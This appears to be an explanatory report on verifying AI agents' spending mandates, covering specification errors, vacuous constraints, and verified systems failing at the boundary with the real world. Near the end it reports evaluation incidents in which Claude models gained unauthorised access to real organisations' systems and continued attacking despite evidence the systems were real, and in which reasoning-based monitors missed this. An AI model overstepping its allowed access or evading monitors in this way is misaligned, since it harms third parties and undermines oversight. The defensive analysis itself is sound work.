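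de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a protocol that would make such checks a routine part of payment. They work for a company, Evolutionairy AI, that is developing it. They argue that existing payment systems can show that an agent had permission and that the money arrived, but not that the agent did what its principal needed. One of their examples is a purchasing agent that wrongly decides a $40,000 part meets the specification and pays for it. The merchant may be honest and deliver exactly what the agent ordered.

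Under RAILS, the parties first sign a statement of the obligation, which includes the acceptance criteria and the minimum standard of evidence. After acting, the agent submits evidence, and third parties such as testing services can add their own. Several verifiers then assess the result. Some are simple programs that check receipts or constraints, and others are language models or people. Each must declare which evidence it relied on, and its vote counts for more if that evidence is of a better class.

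The payment remains provisional until the evidence meets the agreed standard, the verifiers' combined confidence is high enough, any disagreements between them are resolved, and the time for appeals has passed. The protocol's central guarantee is that no financially significant settlement may rest on evidence below that standard. For instance, if the firm doesn't accept the agent's own reports as sufficient, the agent can't get a payment released just by reporting that the printer works.

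That guarantee would be useful, but it concerns the standard of the evidence. If a signed delivery note and an independent test showed that the €480 printer met every acceptance criterion, RAILS would correctly release the payment, and the firm would still have paid €300 too much. To prevent this, the firm would have to add a criterion such as "no suitable printer on supplier A's list was cheaper" and keep a copy of the list from the day of the order.

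Subjective criteria are harder to check. A language model can judge whether a report is clear or a design is attractive, but de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan warn that such judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output, and therefore treat a model's verdict as one signal among several. This reduces the risk from any one judge, but judges that share a bias could all approve the same bad result.

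### Authority and care as separate legal duties

When people delegate decisions to each other, the law has long required the agent to act with care as well as stay within limits. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, sets out these duties in separate sections. Under section 8.09, an agent must act only within its actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. Under section 8.08, it must also act with the "care, competence, and diligence normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances". An agent with special skills must meet the standard of others with those skills.

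The contract of mandate in Italian civil law, on which Racioppi modelled Mandato, has the same division. Article 1711 of the Italian Civil Code forbids the agent to exceed the limits of the mandate. An agent who does so bears the consequences unless the principal later approves. Article 1710 separately requires the agent to carry out the mandate with the diligence of a "good father of a family", the traditional civil-law standard for a sensible person, though courts judge an unpaid agent less strictly.

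Suppose the firm employed a human buyer under the same mandate.

| | Authority | Care |
|---|---|---|
| US Restatement | Section 8.09 | Section 8.08 |
| Italian Civil Code | Article 1711 | Article 1710 |
| What a court asks | Did the principal allow this? | Would a competent agent have done this? |
| A sensible €90 order that takes the month's total to €2,020 | Breach | Probably no breach |
| A €480 printer when a €180 one would do | No breach | Possible breach |

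A gate checks only authority, and more rigidly than the law does. Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. A human buyer who knew that the firm meant its €2,000 limit to include tax would have no authority to spend €2,400, even if the written limit left tax out.

Italian law also lets an agent depart from its instructions if something has happened that the principal doesn't know about, there is no time to ask, and it is reasonable to think the principal would agree. For example, a buyer might go €20 over the limit to get toner the day before a tender is due, but the firm's gate would block the order.

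### A pension fund's investments

The two duties often come up together when an investment manager loses a client's money. In *Laborers National Pension Fund v. Northern Trust Quantitative Advisors* (1999), a US pension fund sued its former manager for buying interest-only securities. These securities pay holders from the interest on a pool of mortgages, so they lose value when rates fall and homeowners repay early.

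US pension law requires a manager to follow the documents that govern the fund, and separately requires it to invest prudently. The trial court held the manager liable, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed, finding that the investment agreement allowed the manager to buy the securities. That finding alone did not settle the case, because the manager also had a duty to invest prudently.

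Instead, the court went on to consider prudence, which depended on how the manager had investigated the securities before buying them and on their role in the whole portfolio, since an investment that is risky alone can reduce the risk of the others. The manager won on this question too. The court stressed that prudence depends on the manager's conduct, not on how the investment performed, so the loss didn't prove carelessness.

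A duty of care is a more realistic standard than choosing the best option every time, which no human manager could do. But it doesn't guarantee good results, and the principal bears the loss when a careful agent's choice turns out badly.

### Who owes the duty when the agent is software?

The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the program can't owe anyone a duty. If the firm runs its own purchasing agent and the agent buys the €480 printer, the overpayment is in effect the firm's own mistake. The firm might have a claim against the software's vendor if the product was defective or fell short of what the vendor promised, depending on the contract.

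A firm is in a better position if it hires a purchasing service that uses an AI agent. The service is then the legal agent and owes the duty of care, whatever software it uses. Because it may have to pay for careless orders, it has a reason to test its agents, set sensible thresholds and check expensive orders. But section 8.08 applies subject to any agreement between the parties, so the service can weaken the duty in its contract.

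It is also unclear what counts as normal care for such a service. A court might compare the service with a competent human buyer, who would look at more than one printer. Or the court might compare it with other AI purchasing services, in which case the standard would be low if they all chose badly.

A legal duty takes effect mainly after the loss, when the principal claims compensation. Few firms would sue over €300, so for small purchases the duty adds little protection beyond the spending limit. For a large investment or a long contract, it may be the only one of these safeguards that covers the agent's judgement. The firm would then need evidence of how the agent reached its decision, including which alternatives it considered and what it had read about them.

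## What if the constraint itself is wrong?

A court can ask what the firm meant by its €2,000 limit, but a gate can only apply the formula it has. If that formula is wrong, the gate enforces the wrong rule, and a proof shows only that the gate applies the formula correctly. The tax mistake was one such specification error, and a mandate can go wrong in several other ways.

### Five errors in one mandate

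| Error | Example | What the verifier proves | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | Nobody writes down the monthly limit | No order exceeds €500 | Forty orders cost €20,000 in a month |
| Mistranslated constraint | The limits apply to prices before tax | Spending before tax stays within €2,000 a month | The firm pays €2,400 |
| Vacuous constraint | "Urgent orders need a manager's approval", but the ordering tool has no way to mark an order as urgent | No order marked urgent goes out without approval | The agent places rush orders without asking anyone |
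| Constraint that is too strict | Someone types €50 instead of €500 | No order exceeds €50 | The gate blocks all five March orders |
| Out-of-date constraint | The firm drops supplier B in April but leaves it on the list | Orders go only to suppliers on the list | The agent keeps buying from B |

The proof succeeds in all five cases. In the last case, the specification was correct when the firm ran the proof. Neither the formula nor the gate's code has changed since, so running the verifier again would give the same result.

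The firm would probably notice the €50 limit within a day, because the agent couldn't buy anything and someone would complain. The other four errors let orders through, so they don't prompt complaints. After months of use, a specification has therefore probably lost most of its overly strict rules but kept many of its overly permissive ones.

A vacuous constraint restricts the agent no more than a missing one would, but the gap is harder to notice. An auditor who reads the specification finds a rule about urgent orders and may conclude that the firm has dealt with them.

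### How often translations go wrong

Firms would more likely have a language model translate their instructions into formulas, as Greenlight does, than write the formulas themselves, so the error rate depends partly on how well models translate. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, and cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations had the right meaning.

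Those figures come from tests of models released in 2024. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language that planning software can read. A typical problem describes how some blocks are stacked and how a robot arm should rearrange them. A program compares the model's translation with a correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same problem.

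OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 24.8 per cent, and Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2 per cent after extra training on the task. Planning software could solve 94.4 per cent of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but most of them didn't match the descriptions. Many errors came from adding object types that the given problems didn't use.

Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested three of them on samples of about 60 problems from the same benchmark.

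| Model | Tested by | Correct without an example | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | 24.8% | – |
| Gemma 2 27B, with extra training | Zuo and colleagues | 34.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Rosa and colleagues | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

Rosa and colleagues let each model revise its answer up to twice, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were already right on 93 to 98 per cent of first attempts. Balyo, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found similar accuracy on less tidy language. Six models translated goals that video game testers had written informally. All got more than 92 per cent right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96 per cent. Some of the remaining failures came from ambiguous wording.

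The range that Dantas and colleagues cite is therefore out of date for the best models. But small error rates add up over a whole mandate. If a model translates each rule correctly 96 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 82 per cent chance of getting all five of the purchasing agent's rules right. For a policy with 88 rules, the chance is about 3 per cent.

These benchmarks also give the model a description that contains everything the translation needs. A firm's instructions often leave something out, and if they don't mention a monthly limit, even a perfect translation won't include one.

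Specifications already in use can be worse than these scores suggest. Bursuc and colleagues (2025) reviewed the specifications in their own benchmark for verified programs. According to Amster and colleagues, about a tenth were too weak and another sixth translated the task poorly. None of these studies covered spending mandates, so they give only a rough idea of how many errors a firm should expect.

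### Constraints that nothing can break

Engineers who verify computer chips learned early to worry about vacuous constraints. A rule such as "every request gets a reply" is true of a chip where nothing can ever send a request. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM (2001) reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* that typically 20 per cent of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a trivially true formula always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the chip's surroundings.

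The 20 per cent figure summarises one team's experience with first runs, before anyone had corrected the formulas. Two recent cases show the problem also occurs in software for agents.

The first is in AP2, Google's payment protocol. Version 0.2 comes with two sample shopping agents. One, for purchases made while the user is away, sets a list of allowed payees and a range for the amount. The other, for purchases the user confirms in person, creates its checkout and payment mandates with no constraints, as Louck and colleagues found when they read the code.

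AP2 checks whether a purchase violates any constraint in the mandate. If the list of constraints is empty, no purchase can violate one, so every purchase passes. The protocol's software tests confirm that an empty list produces no violations. The logic is sound, but according to AP2's security document, the protocol relies on constraints to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do, and this sample has none.

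The omission is easier to defend in this sample than in the other, because the user sees the final cart before approving it. This review doesn't help much when the agent has chosen the more expensive printer because of a false claim, since the cart then looks normal. Companies also tend to build on sample code, and could copy the empty list into their own products. AP2's developers could prevent this by making the check reject any mandate without a maximum amount.

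The second case comes from Moon and Varshney's verification of PocketFlow. Their pipeline gave the language model a template for the safety conditions, with fields such as the files an agent had read. The template fitted their first workflow, which reads files, but not their second, which retrieves documents to answer questions. In a comparison run, they let the model see the workflow's code while it wrote the safety conditions. The model left the ill-fitting field empty, which made the condition on it trivially true, just as "every file on the record is inside the workspace" is true if no file is ever recorded.

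The specification then passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks. One confirms only that Dafny can read the specification and that its types are consistent. The other two check that Dafny rejects a weakened or faulty proof, but they altered the part of the proof about the workflow's general structure, not the conclusions drawn from it, which included the empty condition. Dafny accepted the final proof, and the effect that the condition should have covered went unchecked.

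When the model could not see the code, it used the template's field to stand for the second workflow's own data, and the condition was not vacuous. Moon and Varshney also propose checking that each safety condition applies to something in at least one state the system can reach, because they don't count on withholding the code to prevent the problem.

### Why a better search can make an omission worse

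How much harm an omission does depends partly on how hard the agent searches for ways to improve its score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this with a model in which the principal values all L attributes of the world, such as how much paper and toner a firm has. The agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so once the agent has used them all, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

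The agent keeps changing the world to score higher on its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Lowering a missing attribute frees resources that the agent can use to improve an attribute its objective does mention, which raises its score. The agent therefore can't settle while any missing attribute is above its minimum.

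Suppose the firm has run out of paper and toner, and its agent's objective counts only boxes of paper. A box costs €20 and contains 2,500 sheets. A toner cartridge costs €80 and prints 2,500 pages. These are some ways to spend the month's €2,000.

| Boxes of paper (the agent's score) | Toner cartridges | Pages the firm can print |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50,000 |
| 60 | 10 | 25,000 |
| 80 | 5 | 12,500 |
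| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can split any of these purchases into orders of €500 or less, so all four rows comply with the mandate. An agent that compares only a few plans might choose the second row, but one that compares every permitted plan will choose the last, which leaves the firm unable to print after spending €2,000.

The harm bound is €2,000 for both agents, but the better searcher comes closer to it. A plan chosen at random from the permitted ones would rarely be among the worst for the firm. The agent finds the worst plan because its objective happens to reward that plan. If the objective counted printable pages, the same search would lead to the first row, so better search is harmful only when the objective leaves out something that matters.

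Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when endless optimisation of an incomplete objective makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. The mandate limits the firm's direct spending losses to €2,000 a month, but it has no formula for staff privacy or for how a supplier treats its workers. If the agent could get cheaper paper by giving a supplier the names and habits of the firm's staff, the theorem's reasoning would apply to privacy, and the gate would not stop the agent.

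Current language models often accept the first adequate result they find, so they may be far from the limit the theorem describes. The paper suggests two remedies. The objective can refer to the whole state, for example by telling the agent to leave anything the objective doesn't mention unchanged, or the principal can revise the objective as results come in.

### What counterexamples can reveal

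Formal verification can also find specification errors before the agent runs. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduced the company's verifier for policies in its CEL language, gives an example about ports, the numbered channels that computers use for network connections. The original rule allows ports 80 and 443, but only in the production environment, where the live service runs:

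(production and port 80) or (production and port 443)

An AI agent asked to simplify the rule might write this:

production and port 80 or port 443

CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the new rule allows port 443 everywhere. When the verifier checks whether the two rules are equivalent, it returns a counterexample, a request for port 443 outside production. Tests that used only production requests would have missed the mistake, because both rules give the same result for those requests.

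In a second example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port up to 80 or a port above 1024. The verifier finds a counterexample, port 81. In a third, a policy should refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, but its first condition lets in programs with special privileges without checking for either. The verifier finds a request that should be refused but gets through this way.

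Each time, someone gave the verifier a second statement to compare with the rule, such as an earlier version or a condition that the results had to meet. If the original rule had mistakenly allowed port 443 everywhere, a faithful copy would have passed the equivalence check. A counterexample also doesn't settle what the rule should be, so the engineer still has to decide whether to allow port 81.

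The purchasing firm could find its missing monthly limit by asking the solver for the most the agent can spend in a month. The answer would be that there is no maximum, which would alarm the firm even if it had no figure in mind. Asking whether the agent can ever spend more than €2,000 in a month would also reveal the problem, because the solver would return five orders of €500. But that question is less useful, since anyone who thinks to ask it has already thought of the limit.

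### A mistaken rule with no exceptions

A human buyer who saw a €50 limit on printers would ring the finance director. The gate blocks every printer until someone changes the rule, however obvious the mistake.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, give a possible example of rules that are too strict. They used a language model to translate a policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar rules. Other researchers had written the policy's 88 rules for a benchmark, with help from GPT-5.2. A program rejected drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or vacuous rules, and other models judged whether the drafts matched the original text.

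Mondl and colleagues then checked recorded agent runs against the finished rules. On ordinary tasks, with no attack on the agent, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Of the two rules that blocked most often, one required the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing to a record, and the other required it to get confirmation.

Mondl and colleagues treat the high blocking rate as evidence that their rules cover much of the policy. They did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete, and could not have done so from recorded runs. The agents may also have broken sensible rules. But if a hospital's rules blocked nearly every change to a record, staff would soon look for a way around them. Mondl and colleagues warn that rules that are too narrow lead developers to switch off protection entirely.

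The gate's rigidity makes overly strict rules easier to repair. It refuses the same kind of order every time and can report which rule caused the refusal, so a few refusals are usually enough to find the problem, and one correction fixes it for all later orders. An overly permissive rule produces no refusal for the firm to investigate. The proof may make this kind of error harder to find if people stop checking the agent's orders because they have heard that the system is verified.

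Verification still clearly helps a firm that uses it to look for errors in its rules before the agent starts. Proving only that the gate enforces the rules doesn't show whether the rules are right, so a firm that does just this has to look for errors in them in other ways.

### Testing whether each constraint matters

A vacuity check replaces part of a formula and runs the verifier again. For the rule "if an order is urgent, a manager has approved it", the check replaces "a manager has approved it" with "false". The rule then requires that no order is urgent. If the verifier can prove this stronger rule too, the approval made no difference to whether the original rule held.

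Beer and colleagues' tool also looks for an "interesting witness", a trace that meets the rule in a meaningful way. Here it would be a trace in which an urgent order goes out with a manager's approval. Finding one would give the firm an example of the rule being applied.

The firm has to run the vacuity check on each constraint separately. Moon and Varshney's pipeline ran it on the proof as a whole and so missed one empty condition. Separate checks would still pass the limit on prices before tax and the mistyped €50 limit, because an order can break either of them. They would also pass a specification with no monthly limit, because there would be no formula to test.

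Mutation testing can sometimes find a rule missing from the specification. The tester makes small harmful changes to the gate and checks whether the verifier rejects them. Suppose the gate's programmer remembered the monthly limit but whoever wrote the specification forgot it. If the tester removes the limit from the gate, the verifier will still accept the gate, which shows the tester that the specification lacks the limit.

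| Change to the gate | Result of the proof |
|---|---|
| Allow orders up to €600 | Fails |
| Skip the check on the supplier | Fails |
| Skip the check on the monthly total | Still succeeds |

The third result shows that the specification doesn't require a monthly limit. A programmer could later have removed the check for that limit by accident, and the proof would still have succeeded.

If the programmer also forgot the limit, there is no check to remove, so mutation does not reveal the omission. Mutation can also raise false alarms. Changing "at most €500" to "less than €500.01" makes no difference when all prices are in whole cents, so the proof rightly still succeeds, but someone has to work out why. Mutation also depends on choosing the right changes. In Moon and Varshney's pipeline, a language model chose them, and none exposed the empty condition.

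### Replaying past orders

The firm could run last year's purchases through the new gate to see which ones it would have blocked, much as Greenlight does with past tool calls. If the gate would have refused 380 of the staff's 400 orders because of the €50 limit, the mistake would be easy to notice.

AWS used a comparison of this kind when it rebuilt the engine that decides who may access its customers' data. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how AWS engineers wrote a formal specification and checked it against the existing system's behaviour throughout development. They used about 10¹⁵ samples from real use before they deployed the new engine.

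That was the right test for AWS, which wanted the new engine to behave like the old one. It is less suitable for a firm that wants to know what its rules should be. If staff often bought from a supplier they should have avoided, a rule that allows that supplier will match the records.

Replay is also much better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too permissive. If the firm's staff never spent more than €2,000 in a month, their orders would pass with or without a monthly limit, so replay wouldn't reveal that the limit was missing. An agent may also place very different orders from the ones people placed in the records, especially if someone is manipulating it.

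### Reading the rules back

People are not very good at the most obvious check, which is to read the specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with a rule that limited what the blue team could do, and had to decide whether blue would win with every plan the rule allowed, whether some allowed plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet the rule.

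They were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 33 per cent for choosing at random among the three answers. They usually recognised valid rules, but when a rule allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They tended to approve rules with loopholes, the mistake a firm most needs its reviewers to avoid.

People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Presenting the rules in English text or as a decision tree made no detectable difference. The task was new to most participants, and they had only brief training. A finance director should find "at most €500 an order" much easier to judge than the rules in the experiment, but a mandate with exceptions and time windows would be closer to those rules.

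It may help to show reviewers example orders instead of formulas. Amster and colleagues mention a tool called ARTEMIS, which shows users traces that two possible versions of a rule would treat differently. For the firm's €500 limit, a useful example is a printer that costs €480 before tax and €576 with tax at 20 per cent. The order is allowed if the limit applies before tax and forbidden if it applies after tax, and the director can say which result is right without reading any logic.

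Language models can also do some of the reviewing. A model that is given the requirement "sort a list" and asked whether a formula matches it tends to interpret the formula as sorting, so Amster and colleagues split the job between two models. The first gets only the formula and describes in English what it guarantees. The second compares that description with the original requirement. In one case, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, and the first model described the formula as removing the last.

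On their Dafny examples, this method caught 94.5 per cent of the faulty specifications and accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct ones. The two rates averaged 93.1 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for a single model that saw both texts without further guidance. When they let the first model see the requirement, the second caught fewer faults. The strongest judge they tried gained little from the split, because it already did well alone when given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. All the examples were short, so the results may not carry over to a long policy.

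Rosa and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had a language model review translations into PDDL. They checked 24 of its decisions by hand and found that it had accepted 3 of the 7 faulty translations and rejected 8 of the 17 good ones. The sample is small, but these mistakes are reason enough to test a reviewing model on known errors before trusting it.

All these reviews compare the formula with either a written requirement or the reviewer's memory of what they wanted. If the firm's only instruction is "€500 an order", a model can't determine whether that includes tax. And if nobody has thought about monthly spending, the requirement and the formula will both lack a monthly limit, so comparing them won't reveal the omission.

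A review also only shows whether the constraint is right on the day of the review. When the firm drops supplier B in April, someone has to remember that the purchasing agent has its own list. If nobody does, the agent could spend up to €6,000 with B before the mandate ends on 30 June 2027. The firm then has another chance to notice, because someone must issue a new mandate, though they may just copy the old one.

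## How well does the proved model match the world?

Suppose the firm has corrected every formula in its mandate. By 23 March the agent has spent €1,430, and the gate lets through a fourth order, for €500. A network fault then delivers that order to supplier B twice, and B ships and charges for both copies. The gate's ledger shows €1,930, but the firm has paid €2,430.

The firm wanted the €2,000 limit, and the gate applied it correctly. The error is in the model behind the proof, in which each order reaches the supplier exactly once. Rewriting the formula would fix a wrong constraint, but here the firm has to change the ordering system, for instance by numbering its orders so that suppliers can ignore repeats.

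To find this error, someone has to compare the model's assumptions with the real network, suppliers and bank. Reading the specification would not reveal it, because the formulas are right.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of data on several servers so that a service continues if one server fails. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and simulating faulty networks and disks.

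| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code between the proved program and the network or disk) | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when only part of one came |
| Specification | 2 | One specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
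| The proved protocols | 0 | – |

All 11 shim-layer bugs arose because the proved code's surroundings did not behave as the code assumed. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates in a way that could lose or repeat them. A repeated update could replace newer data with older data. In Verdi, a client could write one command so that the server read it as several, and a gate with that flaw might check one order but send two.

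Nine of the 11 made servers crash or stop responding. If a crash stops all orders until the gate restarts, the firm's limit holds but the agent can't buy anything. If orders go through while the gate is down, as they do with the gates built by Reddy and colleagues, nothing enforces the limit until someone notices.

Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in the protocols of the three verified systems, the rules by which the servers agree on what the data is, though they spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for such errors. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems in everyday use, they counted 12 protocol errors, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and do far more. But these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, so the absence of known errors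 in three of them is good evidence that the proofs worked.

A proved component fails only if the code contains a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or verifier, hides it. In the surrounding code, one mistake is enough to cause a failure. That code is often only a few hundred lines long, so testing it thoroughly is realistic. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test this connecting code detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

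### Verified software in 2026

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any file under one gigabyte returns the original. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described how another AI agent attacked lean-zip with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

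The runtime error is a more serious problem because every proof about a running Lean program depends on the runtime being correct. By contrast, the archive reader's developers could have verified the reader with the same methods.

A verifier's logic can also differ from the program that a computer runs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large position in the text, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, while the compiled code returned the whole text. The company combined the two results into a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick works only if the user allows Lean to rely on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra assumption of the proof. The Lean team fixed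 the mismatch within five days.

In cryptographic software, too, the unverified parts have caused most of the problems. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that stopped the messaging app Signal from decrypting some data. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

In February, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of one of these libraries. Kobeissi's revised paper later reported errors in what Cryspen had verified. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, also describes nine years of experience with an older library, HACL*. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000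 lines generated from verified source.

Some properties are missing from the proof altogether. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write security software and prove 49,280 statements about it. Every proof succeeded, but in the code for SSH, a standard for secure connections, an agent had swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. The proofs for that code ruled out run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list, but did not cover the order of the fields. Philipp found the mistake only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independently written program.

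This was an omitted constraint, but the same test would also catch a wrong model. The purchasing firm could place a few small orders with each supplier and compare the ledger with its bank statement. An agent that writes both the program and its tests may put the same false assumption into both, but a real supplier's system isn't built on that assumption.

Two trusted components can also interpret the same text differently. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that reviewers traced a false proof to such a disagreement in a system where AI agents had built verified programs to check solvers' results. Suppose the firm's gate reads "1.500" as one and a half euros, and a German supplier's program reads it as fifteen hundred. The gate allows the order and the firm pays three times its limit, even though both programs may work as their developers intended.

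*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) comes closest to the firm's situation. It describes a software layer that controls what AI systems may do. The layer's specification was proved correct in Rocq, another proof checker, but the proof did not cover the running program, so tests compared the program with the specification on random inputs. Within the first 188 inputs, they exposed a defect between two subsystems that earlier tests had missed. The program and the specification have since agreed on more than 70,000 inputs.

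These studies indicate where to look for faults in verified systems. None of them estimates how often such systems fail in use, because the researchers set out to find faults.

### A simulation connected to the internet

Some tests of AI models in 2026 relied on a false assumption about the models' surroundings. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

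According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the connection to the outside world. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal when measuring what a model can do. Omitting those safeguards is safe only if nothing the model does can reach the outside world, and that assumption was false.

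Moon and Varshney's containment proof similarly assumes that every effect on the world passes through the gate. These tests had no verified gate, so the incidents did not show a proof failing. But even a correct proof that no action on the simulated machines harms anyone would not have prevented a model from attacking a real company.

A gate could have prevented the incidents if it had controlled the actual network connection and allowed traffic only to listed test machines. Someone would have had to write that list, and the instructions in these tests didn't specify which machines were in scope. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

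The models were poor at noticing that the assumption was false. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models also had a biased tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the most worrying run with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still continued its attack unless the evidence was unambiguous.

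Some monitors had the same weakness. Anthropic tested new ones that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A rule about network addresses doesn't depend on what the model writes. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

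### The case for proofs about physical harm

Some researchers want to prove much more than that a program respects a spending limit. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark presents a plan he developed with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argues that guardrails that only try to prevent harm are inadequate against an opponent far more intelligent than people. Because even that opponent can't break the laws of physics, he proposes building systems in which the worst harms are physically impossible.

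People would write the specification, and a powerful AI would produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. The proof might be far too long for anyone to read, but a program could check it, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark points out that a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the tool, just as the firm doesn't have to trust its purchasing agent.

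If no AI can write the tool directly, Tegmark suggests training a neural network to do the task and then extracting what it has learned as ordinary code. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to do binary addition, had a program translate its method into Python, and proved in Dafny that the result adds any two numbers correctly. This is a toy example, as Tegmark says, but the proof covers infinitely many sums that were not in the training data.

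David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In it, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states what is acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly. In Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a British research programme that grew out of Dalrymple's ideas, a specification can set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is:

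P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

Here ε is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. If an electricity grid has a 1 per cent chance of a blackout without an AI controller, and ε is 0.1 percentage points, the chance with the controller must be at most 1.1 per cent. If nobody knows the right probabilities, the verifier could require this limit on added risk to hold in every one of a range of plausible models. The proof would remain valid despite many errors in any single model, but it would guarantee nothing if the real grid behaved like none of them.

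### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these plans, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physical harm happens in a world that nobody can describe completely. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. The proof did not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee the landing as a whole. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of that risk.

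Biology is even harder to model, because proving that a new virus could not harm people might require simulating its effects on a human body for years. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A buyer with a perfect proof about a DNA synthesis machine would still need to know that the actual machine matched the one in the proof.

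Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model is close enough to reality. He would rather people spent that time asking directly which dangers worry them and why. He also doubts that ordinary verified programs can compete with neural networks at the tasks networks do best. He adds that a tool that only recommends actions becomes an agent once someone adds a short loop to carry them out.

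Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design machines so that proofs about them are possible, as programmers do with a gate. He adds that physicists have precise laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have reliable models of many materials and devices. A proof doesn't always require a simulation. For an ideal weight on a spring, conservation of energy limits how far the weight can move, so nobody has to calculate its position at every moment.

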